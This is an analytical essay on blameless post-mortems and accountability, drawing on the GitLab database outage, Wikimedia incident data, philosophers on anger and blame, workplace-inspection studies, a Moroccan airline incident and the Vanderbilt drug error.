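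Careful wording can remove information as well as blame. Google's first book quotes an engineer's complaint that a system has been "breaking weekly for the last three quarters", and offers a blameless rewrite about preventing "annoying pages" (alerts to the engineer on duty). The rewrite is more polite, but it omits how often the system broke, which is the best reason to replace it.

### GitLab's deleted database

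GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, let the public follow one of its reviews almost from the start. GitLab.com kept its database on a primary server, which served users, and a secondary server, which held a standby copy. On the evening of 31 January 2017, a surge of activity, partly spam, left the secondary so far behind the primary that copying stopped.

According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), engineers emptied the secondary to start again, but the copying tool hung without explanation. The tool normally waits silently for the primary to respond, but neither GitLab's manual nor the tool's official documentation made that clear. At about 23:30 UTC, one engineer guessed that leftover files were the obstacle and deleted the database directory on the primary, which he mistook for the secondary. He stopped the command within seconds of noticing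 his mistake, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

GitLab had four ways of getting the data back, at least on paper.

| Safeguard | What engineers found that night |
|---|---|
| Daily backup file in online storage | The storage was empty. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and kept failing, and the mail system rejected its error messages. |
| Daily disk snapshots by the hosting provider | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers, because staff assumed the other backups were enough. |
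| Copy on the secondary server | Engineers had just deleted it. |
| Snapshots made for a test system | These worked. One was almost 24 hours old and another about six. |

GitLab's first account (2017), published the day after the incident, shows that the engineer who deleted the database happened to have made a snapshot six hours earlier, for an unrelated test. Without it, the company would have lost almost a day of data.

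GitLab's site was down for about 18 hours, mainly because the snapshot was stored on slow, cheap disks. GitLab estimated that it had permanently lost data affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The projects' code, which it stored separately, survived.

In its first account, GitLab called the engineer "team-member-1" and said he had meant to stop for the night at around 23:00 his time, but then the copying failed. He had put his real name in working notes that GitLab later made public. He did not mind, but GitLab decided to remove names in future because other engineers might. The chief executive apologised personally to users.

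GitLab analysed the outage with the "5 Whys", a technique in which each answer becomes the subject of the next question. The results lend some support to Cook. When GitLab asked why the site went down, it traced the overloaded database back to a troll who had reported a GitLab employee for abuse, after which someone accidentally scheduled the employee's account for deletion. It also asked why recovery took so long and found, more usefully, that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them. GitLab didn't ask in either case how an engineer could mistake one server for the other, though its list of repairs included making the servers' command prompts easier to tell apart.

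That list had 15 items, including automatic tests of the backups. By the time GitLab published the post-mortem, ten days after the deletion, it was taking snapshots every hour and had put a backup monitor on a public web page. It chose to make mistakes easy to undo rather than block dangerous commands, since data can disappear in many other ways. Thirteen items had tracking numbers, but "Assign an owner for data durability" did not, although the lack of an owner was why nobody had tested the backups.

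GitLab also streamed the recovery live, to as many as 5,000 viewers at once. Increment's *The benefits of transparency* reports that GitLab then changed its instructions for on-call staff so that it would stream every severe outage.

### Whether services become more reliable

Google says "with confidence" that its investment in post-mortems has led to fewer outages. It gives no figures, and a company that takes post-mortems seriously probably also invests in testing and monitoring, which could reduce outages too. Google's more specific evidence is a similar but milder incident three years after the erased-disk outage. Some of the relay machines went out of service, and Google credits the earlier repairs with greatly limiting the damage. This is believable, but it is a single example that Google chose.

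Survey researchers have more data, though mostly about workplace culture rather than post-mortems. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023*, from Google's DORA survey programme, found 30% higher organisational performance in teams with "generative" cultures, where people share bad news freely and treat failure as a reason to investigate. That may be because successful companies find it easier to be generous about mistakes.

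*Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies and linked psychological safety to better teamwork, software quality and job satisfaction. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 112 studies, but only limited evidence that attempts to increase psychological safety work or have lasting effects.

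None of this is a controlled trial of blameless review, and Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning From Software Failures* that there is no established way to measure the value of such practices. Counting repeated outages may not work, because Cook argues that an identical accident is already extremely unlikely, as the flaws in a system keep changing. If he is right, a company can't credit its post-mortem when the same outage doesn't recur.

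Cook's claim seems too strong for software, at least if similar failures count. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues interviewed ten flight-software engineers at a national space research centre, and all of them had seen the same types of failure more than once. One recalled a project manager phoning in tears because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the fault as one colleagues had fixed three months earlier.

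The centre had no regular process for learning from failures, so these interviews don't show that blameless reviews fail. But the interviewees described obstacles other than fear, which a promise not to punish people would not have helped with. Everyone cited a lack of time, and other barriers included staff turnover and scattered documents. Five engineers at other organisations described much the same problems.

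### Repairs that nobody makes

Reed describes the typical post-mortem as a one-hour meeting where people go through the timeline and then hurriedly list repairs, which may get lost under other work. In industry survey data he cites, 91% of respondents saw recording these repairs as the core purpose of the post-mortem.

The best evidence on whether the repairs happen comes from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia and publishes its incident reports. In *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, Pope and Sillito (2026) followed up 477 reports from 2015 to 2024, with 1,362 action items. About 30% of the items did not link to any tracked work, so the records don't show whether anyone did them. Engineers had completed 72.6% of the 810 public tasks linked from the reports by spring 2025, compared with 61.6% of a sample of other tasks. Much of that gap arose because engineers closed more of the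 other tasks as duplicates or invalid. Excluding tasks closed for those reasons, the rates are about 75% and 71%.

Reviews at Wikimedia led to changes, but slowly. The median closed task had taken 68 days, compared with 29 for other work, and a quarter had taken 447 days or more. Higher-priority tasks did not generally finish sooner, and engineers lost track of some tasks. Part of the delay was reasonable, because engineers often had to investigate further before they knew what to change.

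Pope and Sillito followed the changes only until engineers added them to the code, so they can't say whether the site became more reliable. Incident reports fell from 124 in 2015–16 to 55 in 2023–24, which could mean that there were fewer incidents or that engineers wrote up fewer of them.

Google tries to get repairs finished by rewarding people for closing action items as well as for writing post-mortems. Reed argues that the list of action items matters less than critics think. He observed 12 engineers at a high-performing company for three months and found that they used post-mortems largely to correct their understanding of how systems and teams worked together. One review showed that a customer support team in another state was handling many security problems and had no way to contact the security engineers.

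Teams at that company could also decide to make no repairs and accept small outages. That may be sensible, but it makes reviews hard to check, because a team can leave an empty list of repairs whether it learned a lot or ignored the problem. Lessons without repairs can also be vague. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) describes engineers at a large technology company who summed up a failure affecting millions of users as "configuration is code", then debated over lunch what that meant.

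### Blame that readers supply

Readers may still blame someone for an incident even when the post-mortem is written without blame. Google concedes that blameless post-mortems are hard to write because the format "clearly identifies the actions that led to the incident". A label such as "team-member-1" hides a name from the public, but colleagues who know who was on duty can identify the person.

One approach is to make it harmless to be identified as the person who caused an incident. Google describes an engineer whose change took down a critical service for four minutes, and who afterwards received two small bonuses and applause from thousands of colleagues, including the company's founders. But the bonuses were for reversing the change so quickly, and an engineer whose mistake shut the service down for a day might have been treated differently.

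In TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does*, Reed calls the blameless post-mortem a myth. He argues that people blame to relieve their own discomfort and can't stop just because a company tells them to. He wants "blame-aware" reviews, in which the group admits the urge to blame, lets people express it productively, and then returns to the circumstances of the incident. This includes self-blame, because an engineer's apology for mistyping a command can end the inquiry as effectively as an accusation.

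Reed's claim that evolution has "hardwired" people for blame relies on thin evidence, a TED talk. His example from practice is more convincing. At one company, reviews stayed hostile despite efforts to improve them, because a senior vice president held separate weekly meetings where subordinates had to explain outages and "take responsibility", so they came prepared to blame each other. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a vendor's guide, has since adopted Reed's view but kept the term "blameless".

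Defenders of blameless reviews can answer that they never promised to eliminate feelings of blame. Allspaw promised only that engineers could give a full account without punishment, and he expected hindsight bias to persist. On that reading, Reed is mostly advising on how to keep that promise.

In an example from Google's workbook, a vice president says that someone must have known a change was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. Google suggests asking instead whether there were any warning signs, and why "we" might have dismissed them. A nervous engineer is more likely to answer the reworded question. But if one manager had dismissed the warning, the new wording would make it easier for that manager to stay quiet.

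### What the practice takes for granted

In a blameless post-mortem, as Google defines it, reviewers assume that everyone involved had good intentions. This is reasonable when those people built the service, want it to work and have to get up at night when it breaks. It would be a poor assumption about an employee who was stealing data, and the procedure is not designed to detect theft.

People also forgive more easily when they can repair the damage. Google had its machines running again in two days, and GitLab recovered most of its data. Reed understands why people doubt blamelessness when an outage threatens the company's existence, as one did at Knight Capital, a trading firm that faulty software nearly ruined in 2012. But people can be less motivated to learn from damage that is easy to repair. Engineers at the space centre thought that hardware teams reviewed failures more rigorously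 because hardware is expensive to fix, whereas software only needs an update. One colleague disagreed, pointing out that approval for an update on the space station can take up to a year.

Blameless review works best when the employer bears most of the loss. An outage can cost a company sales or force it to pay contractual penalties, so it has a reason to make repairs even if it punishes nobody. The GitLab outage held up the company's staff as well as its customers, because GitLab builds its own software on GitLab.com. A company has less reason to make repairs when the loss falls on outsiders, who also have no say in whether to forgive. GitLab's users lost data through backup failures they could not have known about, and they received an apology, a detailed explanation and a list of planned repairs.

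## What anger and consequences contribute

The victims of a failure, such as GitLab's users or a pedestrian hit by a delivery van, may feel that somebody owes them an answer, regardless of how this affects the number of reports staff file.

### Resentment and responsibility

*Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, is a classic defence of the idea that somebody owes people an answer when they are harmed. Someone who treads on your hand may hurt you just as much by accident as out of contempt, but contempt provokes a resentment that the accident doesn't. Strawson's explanation is that people demand some goodwill from each other and resent its absence. They feel indignation when someone denies it to a third person, and guilt when they have failed to show it themselves. He writes that "the making of the demand *is* the proneness to such attitudes", so on his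 account holding someone responsible consists largely in being disposed to react like this.

Some pleas soften resentment by excusing the act. "He didn't know" and "they left him no alternative" suggest that the driver showed as much regard for others as anyone could ask, and he is still someone who can answer for what he does. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", exempt the person. People then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

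Blameless reviews of honest error rely on excuses, and these are often good ones, as when the SabreTech mechanics had no caps to fit. But people normally hear an excuse before deciding whether to accept it, while a blameless reviewer accepts it in advance. If a manager had read three complaints about a broken alarm and thrown them away, the excuse would be false. Reviewers who still attributed the decision to "the system" would spare the manager a penalty, but they would be treating the manager as a faulty part to be adjusted and, on Strawson's account, no longer as a responsible adult.

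Strawson allows that people can take the objective attitude towards normal adults for a while, including "as an aid to policy", though he thinks they can't keep it up for long. This is consistent with people setting resentment aside for an afternoon's review to find out what happened. An organisation that never later asked whether anyone had wronged someone else would be harder to defend.

Strawson's argument doesn't settle how large a fine should be or whether anyone should lose a job. It is also unclear how far evidence about reporting rates could count against it. Strawson objects to accounts that treat blame solely as a tool of social control, which suggests that such evidence couldn't count for much. But McGeer (2014) reads him as partly a consequentialist, who defends holding people responsible in part because of what the practice achieves. On that reading, it would matter a good deal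 if blame made hospitals more dangerous.

### Anger that fits but does no good

A defender of blameless review could accept that resentment is natural and still ask people to restrain it, because angry responses make staff hide things. In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2018) calls this kind of argument the counterproductivity critique. Her main example is a 1965 debate at Cambridge, where the writer James Baldwin described what slavery and its aftermath had done to Black Americans. His conservative opponent, William F. Buckley, did not dispute the history, but asked what anyone should do about it now and warned that Black anger would meet with white violence.

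Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger usually makes things worse. She asks whether it can be apt all the same, meaning that it fits what happened. An unfaithful lover who says "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more" may be making an accurate prediction, but has also given the other person a further reason to be angry. On her account, anger is apt only if all of these hold:

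- The thing it is about really was a moral violation, and not merely a disappointment.
- The angry person knows about the violation.
- The violation is what made them angry.
- The anger is in proportion to it.

Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knew the world was unjust and always acted correctly, but felt nothing about the injustice, would be missing something. Expressing anger also calls on other people to recognise the wrong. Victims who have to suppress their anger to improve their situation lose something of value, and she calls having to make that choice an affective injustice. She argues that critics owe an explanation of why anger's bad effects should settle the matter, though she doesn't claim that anger should always win.

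The conditions for fitting anger are hard to meet after an accident. On the first evening, the pedestrian's family knows only that a van rolled into their relative. They may be furious with the driver, then learn a month later that managers had disconnected the alarm. Srinivasan holds that such mistaken anger is excusable but not fitting. Families who want to be angry at the right people therefore have a reason to want the driver to talk freely.

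Her argument does, however, expose a problem with the case for dispassion. If the delivery firm tells the family that their anger will stop drivers from reporting, it may be right. But drivers fear reports mainly because of what the firm might do with them, so the firm is using its own disciplinary habits as a reason for the family to stay calm. Srinivasan makes the same complaint about critics of political anger, who treat its bad effects as fixed when they depend largely on how others choose to respond.

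The argument gives less support to penalties than to anger. Srinivasan writes mainly about victims of systematic injustice, and she defends an emotion. A hospital can respect a family's anger without acting on it. She also accepts that there can be moral reasons against anger that harms other people. If a public outcry stopped a driver from reporting the next broken alarm, somebody else would be injured, and that person's interests count too.

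### Repair instead of payback

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that anger is nearly always a mistake. In *Transitional Anger* (2015), she argues that it rests in some cases on "futile magical thinking" and in others on "defective values". The magical thinking is the belief that the offender's suffering will undo the harm, but dismissing the driver does not heal an injured leg. The defective value is a wish to lower the offender's status. She told an audience in New Zealand that anger is "of dubious value in both life and the law", according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Anger, and the politics of blame* (2018).

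Nussbaum makes one exception, for what she calls Transition-Anger. Someone who feels it is outraged by the wrong but wants improvement, not payback, and she advises angry people to move to it as quickly as they can. Her model for institutions comes from Aeschylus. At the end of the *Oresteia*, Athena sets up a court to replace blood vengeance and persuades the Furies, the goddesses of revenge, to join the city. In *Martha C. Nussbaum's Jefferson Lecture in the Humanities*, she rejects the usual reading, in which the law simply accommodates vengeful feelings, because she thinks the Furies themselves have to change. She can accept penalties that prevent future harm, but she doesn't accept the wish to make someone suffer as a reason for them.

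Srinivasan replies that anger need not involve a wish for revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to recognise the pain they caused, and would get no satisfaction from hearing that the friend had broken a leg. Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse*, goes further and argues that Transition-Anger is itself an affective injustice, because victims have to quickly convert their anger into something more like compassionate hope.

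Srinivasan seems right that some angry people want the wrong to be recognised more than they want the wrongdoer to suffer. But her disagreement with Nussbaum matters less to an organisation than to a victim, because Nussbaum also wants people to be outraged by a wrong and to say so. Participants can't do that in a post-mortem that assumes everyone had good intentions. Someone else has to, such as a court, a regulator, or a chief executive who apologises for a particular decision instead of for "any inconvenience".

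### Who pays for the precaution

A firm that recognises a risk may still have too little incentive to reduce it if outsiders would bear most of the harm. Suppose a precaution costs a firm 4 million and cuts the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. The accident would cost the firm 20 million and outsiders 100 million. The precaution saves the firm an average of 2 million (10% of 20 million), so the firm declines to buy it. It would save society as a whole an average of 12 million (10% of 120 million), which is three times its cost.

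A blameless post-mortem can tell the firm that the precaution exists. If the firm already knew, the post-mortem changes nothing, because the firm would still be paying 4 million to save 2 million. Making the firm liable for the whole loss reverses the decision. More generally, if the firm has to pay a share λ of the outsiders' loss, it buys the precaution when

0.1 × (20 + 100λ) > 4

which holds for any λ above 0.2. The firm doesn't need to bear the full loss for the threat to work in this case, but it does need to expect that it will really have to pay.

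| What the firm expects to pay for, if there is an accident | Average saving from the precaution | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own loss only | 2 million | No |
| The whole loss | 12 million | Yes |
| The whole loss, but it has only 30 million before going bankrupt | 3 million | No |
| Its own loss, plus the outsiders' loss if they can prove their case, which happens one time in 20 | 2.5 million | No |

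The last two rows show why liability alone may not be enough for accidents that could ruin a firm, or for harms that victims have trouble tracing. Inspection or compulsory insurance can help in these cases because both impose costs before an accident. Penalties on the firm also may not give the manager who would have to approve the 4 million a personal reason to do so, for example if that manager expects to change jobs within two years.

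Anger may make the threat of liability more credible than calm calculation would, although this is an argument from theory and not a measured effect. A legislature could impose liability and a judge could enforce it without anger, but someone has to bring the lawsuit, and the expense and misery may outweigh what a family can expect to win. A firm can count on many victims giving up if it expects them to weigh this calmly, but not if it expects them to be furious.

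### Inspections and press releases

The best evidence that outside pressure makes workplaces safer comes from inspections, because some regulators have chosen at random which workplaces to inspect. California's workplace safety agency did this in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

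Levine (2012) told Congress that 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that inspections drive firms out of business. The researchers also found no clear effect on jobs, pay or sales.

A larger federal trial makes the benefit look less certain. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, which funded it, reports that over about four years, being chosen for inspection led to 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep people off work. The reduction was 4% at the workplaces inspectors visited. If inspections had no effect, a result at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the evidence "highly suggestive" but not yet strong. Inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years, which would have narrowed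 the gap. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) analysed the same programme in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* and estimated that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Inspections probably reduce injuries modestly.

These trials measured the effect of inspections and can't isolate the effect of punishment, because an inspector can both impose a fine and point out a hazard that the manager hadn't noticed. Levine lists both as possible reasons for the improvement. One environmental study separates them better. According to Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, Shimshack and Ward found that pollution inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations statewide, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Other plants could not have learned much about their own equipment from someone else's inspection, so the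 fine itself probably changed their behaviour.

Johnson's own study tests the effect of publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule, which it didn't announce publicly, that its regional offices should issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. A firm with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, except that the local newspaper may write about the first. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at workplaces in the same sector near firms just above and just below the cutoff.

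After a press release, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces within five kilometres, a fall of 73%. There were also fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection, which are harder to hide than violations such as a missing guardrail. Johnson (2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The paper's 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, so it depends heavily on the method. The estimate is so large partly because one release affects many workplaces. Johnson (2022) reports an effect on workplaces up to 50 kilometres away, about three-quarters as large as the effect of inspecting each one.

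According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), workplaces in areas with strong unions improved a great deal after the publicity, while those in areas with weak unions did not improve at all. Johnson's explanation is that a press release gives workers something to use in negotiations, if they have the power to negotiate. Shame seems to have changed little unless someone could put pressure on employers who ignored it.

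These measures subjected firms to fines and press coverage, and none punished a worker for a mistake. Most of the evidence came from inspectors who did not need anyone to confess. The studies give good support for consequences for organisations, but almost none for disciplining individual workers.

### Learning from disasters, and forgetting

Serious failure can put pressure on an organisation even when no regulator fines it. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) compared how past successes and failures affected the later performance of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the knowledge they gained from failures faded more slowly. How much they learned from a failure also depended on its size.

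This is nearly the opposite of what Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found when individuals guessed the meaning of symbols. A rocket that explodes in front of a launch company's customers is much harder to ignore than a wrong answer on a screen. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes launch failures as "high profile and hard to conceal", so fear of disclosure also has less chance to interfere with learning. The result may not apply to a drug error that only one nurse knows about.

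The study also does not show which part of a failure leads organisations to learn. A rocket explosion produces evidence about what broke, along with embarrassment, lost contracts and often an official inquiry. The evidence would help even if nobody blamed the company. Someone who favours dispassion can therefore accept the finding and attribute the learning to better information.

The shuttle programme suggests that information isn't always enough. In October 2002, foam came off Atlantis's fuel tank and struck one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam struck Columbia. The earlier flight had given NASA a clear warning, but no one had died and no commission was investigating. According to Morgan in *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Madsen recommends drawing lessons from smaller, less damaging mistakes rather than concluding that organisations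 need disasters.

The attention that follows a disaster doesn't last either. Pamela Haunschild and colleagues studied drug companies and described a cycle in which a serious error turns a firm's attention to safety. As time passes without another, attention drifts back to efficiency and new products, and the risk of a serious error grows again. If that is typical, a burst of public anger will lead to repairs, but some of them will lapse once the anger has passed. Regular scrutiny, like INPO's visits to nuclear plants, has the advantage of continuing when nothing has gone wrong.

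### What penalties do to information

Penalties that make firms more careful can also make them more secretive. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, the precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 5%, and the firm is liable for the whole loss. The firm buys the precaution. For another 1 million, it could also keep damaging facts out of its records, so that outsiders would recover only half of their losses. With a 5% chance of an accident, that saves the firm 2.5 million on average, so it pays for secrecy too. The precaution is still worthwhile, because it saves the firm 7 million and costs 4 million. Outsiders are safer than they were without liability, but if the accident happens, nobody else will learn much from it.

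A separate penalty for concealment would have to cost the firm more than 1.5 million on average to make secrecy unprofitable here. There is some evidence that such penalties work. Levine mentions that in the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. The injury rates that very large factories reported then more than doubled. Factories are unlikely to have become twice as dangerous, so the fines probably led firms to report injuries they had been leaving out.

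The same episode shows that reported injuries can mislead a regulator that uses them to decide whom to inspect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that this practice sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply with the rules, and misses dangerous firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately. Levine and his colleagues avoided the problem in California by using workers' compensation claims to count injuries, since an inspection doesn't change the incentive to file a claim.

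In aviation, the signs that penalties suppress reports, such as the fall in reporting after the Amsterdam trial, come from cases where pilots or controllers faced penalties personally. Nobody has measured whether fining their employer would have reduced reporting as much.

### Answering for a decision or for its result

Whether accountability makes people think better depends on what they have to account for. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people weigh evidence more carefully and self-critically when they know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached a decision. It helps if they don't know which answer their audience prefers, and if they regard the audience as well informed and entitled to ask. People who expect to be judged by results alone don't improve as reliably, and may cling to a failing plan because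 they have already invested in it. When people learn only after committing to a decision that they must justify it, they tend to defend it.

The last finding weakens the case for relying on hearings after an accident, because by then the manager has made the decision and knows how it turned out, which is when people are most inclined to defend themselves. A standing rule that managers write down why they are ignoring a warning, before anyone knows whether it matters, should do more good. Most of the experiments were low-stakes laboratory studies, so the size of the benefit in a real firm is uncertain.

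Judging individuals by results also punishes bad luck. Suppose 100 managers take every reasonable care and each still has a 2% chance of a serious accident every year. On average, two of them will have one each year, and firing them would achieve nothing. A careless manager with a 6% chance will get through 94% of years without one. But a firm with 100 depots will have about two accidents a year if its managers are careful and about six if they are careless, so a penalty for each accident reflects how careful the firm is fairly well.

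This is a reason to hold managers accountable for how they make decisions and firms accountable for the outcomes. It is only a partial answer, because judging people by process can encourage them to produce paperwork. The inspector at Boeing's factory, for example, followed a process by checking signatures instead of the aircraft.

### Rules that nobody answers for

Some organisations make decisions in a way that leaves nobody accountable for them. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies calls this an accountability sink. One of his examples is from 1999, when 440 squirrels arrived at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam without the right import papers. Government rules required the airline KLM to destroy them, and its staff put them through an industrial shredder. The staff were following instructions, and the officials who wrote the instructions had not pictured this case, so nobody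 was clearly to blame for an obviously horrific act.

Davies cares most about how deflecting anger affects information. A passenger who complains at an airline desk is talking to someone who can't change the policy, and the organisation has made sure that whoever can change it never hears the complaint. The passenger's anger is information about a bad rule. Davies describes an organisation that blocks this information by deflecting anger, whereas defenders of dispassion usually worry that anger itself blocks information.

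A blameless post-mortem can become an accountability sink if it concludes only that "the system failed". Google's model guards against this by giving every repair an owner. Someone who has to explain in March why a repair due in January is unfinished is accountable, even though nobody blamed them for the outage. GitLab came closer to a sink, because nobody owned its task to appoint an owner for data durability. A fair test of a post-mortem is whether an outsider harmed by the incident could learn from it who has the power to change what went wrong, and could ask that person questions.

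Rules that remove discretion can be useful. They keep clerks from taking bribes to make exceptions, and they give a surgeon in an emergency a protocol that other people have agreed to support. But they cause problems when nobody is accountable for either the decision or the rule.

### The captain who switched off the warning

Blameless review is hardest to justify when someone takes a risk on purpose. In 2018 a Royal Air Maroc Express turboprop touched the sea while approaching an airport in northern Morocco in poor visibility, then climbed away and landed safely elsewhere. The captain had switched off the system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, so that it wouldn't distract him while he deliberately broke the rules for the approach. Afterwards he tried unsuccessfully to hide what he had done.

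Reviewers who assumed that the captain acted reasonably on what he knew would be wrong. They could still ask why his actions made sense to him, and would learn that he intended to descend below the permitted height and knew that the alarm would sound. In an online discussion of the case, one participant objected that a truly blameless process would presumably have left him flying. A former reliability engineer replied that firing him would have hidden a larger problem. In the engineer's view, the airline had somehow come to accept captains taking such risks and bullying their first officers, and that would continue after he had gone.

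The engineer also argued that this was a good case for blameless review, because neither an airline nor its pilots want a crash. That is true, but they can want to avoid one to different degrees. If a shortcut adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of crashing each time, and a captain takes it 500 times in a career, the captain's added risk is about 0.5%. Some people would accept that in return for fewer diversions and earlier evenings at home. If 1,000 of the airline's captains reason the same way, the airline should expect about five crashes.

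Another reply is that a promise of no punishment removes one motive for concealment but not the wish to keep an advantage. Suppose the airline promised not to fire the captain, he told the truth, and investigators found that senior captains had too much power. If the airline can reduce that power, captains who benefit from it have a reason to lie even without a threat of punishment. Reviewers don't know at the start whether they are dealing with an honest mistake or with someone protecting an advantage, and assuming good intentions is a poor way to find out.

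The promise was less useful than usual here because the investigators managed without the captain's honesty. Making it to the first officer would have been more useful, since the first officer had watched the captain break the rules and might have known whether the captain often did so.

Some methods from blameless systems still work in this case. Investigators can keep what the captain tells them out of the courtroom and look for the pressures that made his behaviour normal. The airline can also stop him from flying because he is dangerous, without claiming that he deserves to suffer, much as Danish law lets an employer withdraw a controller's certificate to ensure competence. The captain may not notice much difference between this and punishment. But if he came back, the lack of consequences would silence people like the first officer. An employee who reports a reckless superior and has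 to sit next to him again a month later learns that reporting achieves nothing and may make the next flight worse.

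## Telling honest error from culpable conduct

An airline can easily justify grounding the Royal Air Maroc captain, because he broke the rules on purpose and knew what they were for. Most people who cause harm at work are harder to classify. Just culture, the main attempt at a compromise between blameless review and punishment, depends on a test that separates honest error from reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. Hospitals have used such tests since the early 2000s, and the prosecution of a Tennessee nurse showed how hard they are to apply.

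### Marx's classes and Reason's questions

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who worked in aviation before turning to health care, sorts conduct into three classes.

| Class | What the person does | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Something other than what they meant to do | A driver forgets the handbrake | Redesign the system |
| At-risk behaviour | Takes a shortcut without seeing the risk, or believing it justified | A driver skips the handbrake at quick stops, as colleagues do | Coaching |
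| Reckless behaviour | Consciously disregards a substantial risk | A driver skips it on a steep hill above a playground, knowing the van has rolled there before | Possible discipline |

According to *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, an organisation should base its response on the kind of behaviour, not on the outcome alone. It would then treat two drivers who behaved the same way alike, even if one van stopped against the kerb and the other hit a pedestrian.

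The boundary between at-risk and reckless behaviour depends on what the person was aware of, which often only that person knows. A driver who admits "I knew it might roll" risks discipline, but would get coaching for saying "it never crossed my mind". The test therefore gives people a reason not to be candid about what they were thinking.

James Reason proposed a sequence of questions in a 1997 book. They rely more on facts that other people can check.

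1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? If so, was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, this may be recklessness. If not, the system produced the violation.
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same in that situation? If not, and if poor training or inexperience doesn't explain the difference, this may be negligence.
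5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, the error may still be blameless, but the person may need retraining or counselling.

The question about a comparable colleague is called the substitution test, and Reason took it from the aviation researcher Neil Johnston. A manager asks people who do the same job whether they could be sure they would have acted differently, given what the person knew at the time. This guards against comparing a real worker with an ideal one. But the colleagues usually know how the incident ended, so hindsight can still influence them. The test also measures what is normal, which may not be safe. NASA's managers could all have passed it while they were getting used to foam strikes.

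### A drug error at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville took Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old recovering from a brain bleed, for a scan. She was claustrophobic, and a doctor prescribed a sedative called Versed. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a federal inspection report with the hospital's replies, gives the sequence. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.)

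A pharmacist verified the prescription for Versed at 2:49 p.m. Ten minutes later a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, used the override function on an automated drug cabinet, which lets nurses take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. She typed "VE". The cabinet searched by generic name, and Versed is a brand name, so the search brought up vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The screen displayed a warning in a red box that overrides were for urgent orders.

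Vaught took the first drug on the list. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name again, and she did not stay to monitor Murphey after the injection. WBIR, a Tennessee television station, reports that Murphey was alone for up to 30 minutes before someone noticed she wasn't breathing. Staff got her pulse back, but she died the next day.

A colleague found the leftover drug and showed it to Vaught, who went straight to the doctors. "I told them right then it was my mistake," she later told the inspectors. The hospital fired her about a week after she reported the mistake. One of its officials told inspectors that staff had been open with the family about a drug error. But nobody had recorded the vecuronium in Murphey's chart or mentioned it to the medical examiner, who at first attributed her death to natural causes. The hospital's settlement with the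 family barred them from discussing it.

Vaught's candour gave the hospital most of the facts on the first day, and the hospital quickly made one important safety change. A working group met in January 2018, and from 1 March nurses could no longer get vecuronium by override. The group left a similar drug, rocuronium, on the override list because doctors might need it in an emergency. The hospital made most of the other changes only after an anonymous complaint led to an unannounced inspection that autumn. CMS found that the hospital had not thoroughly analysed the event and all its causes.

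The hospital then changed the cabinets so that nurses have to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug by override. It also rewrote its policies on high-risk drugs, which had listed vecuronium but gave no guidance on monitoring patients after they received it. Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018) notes that the hospital's Medicare payments could have been at risk. The threat of a penalty seems to have made the hospital look for causes beyond the nurse, and fear had not kept it from learning about the error.

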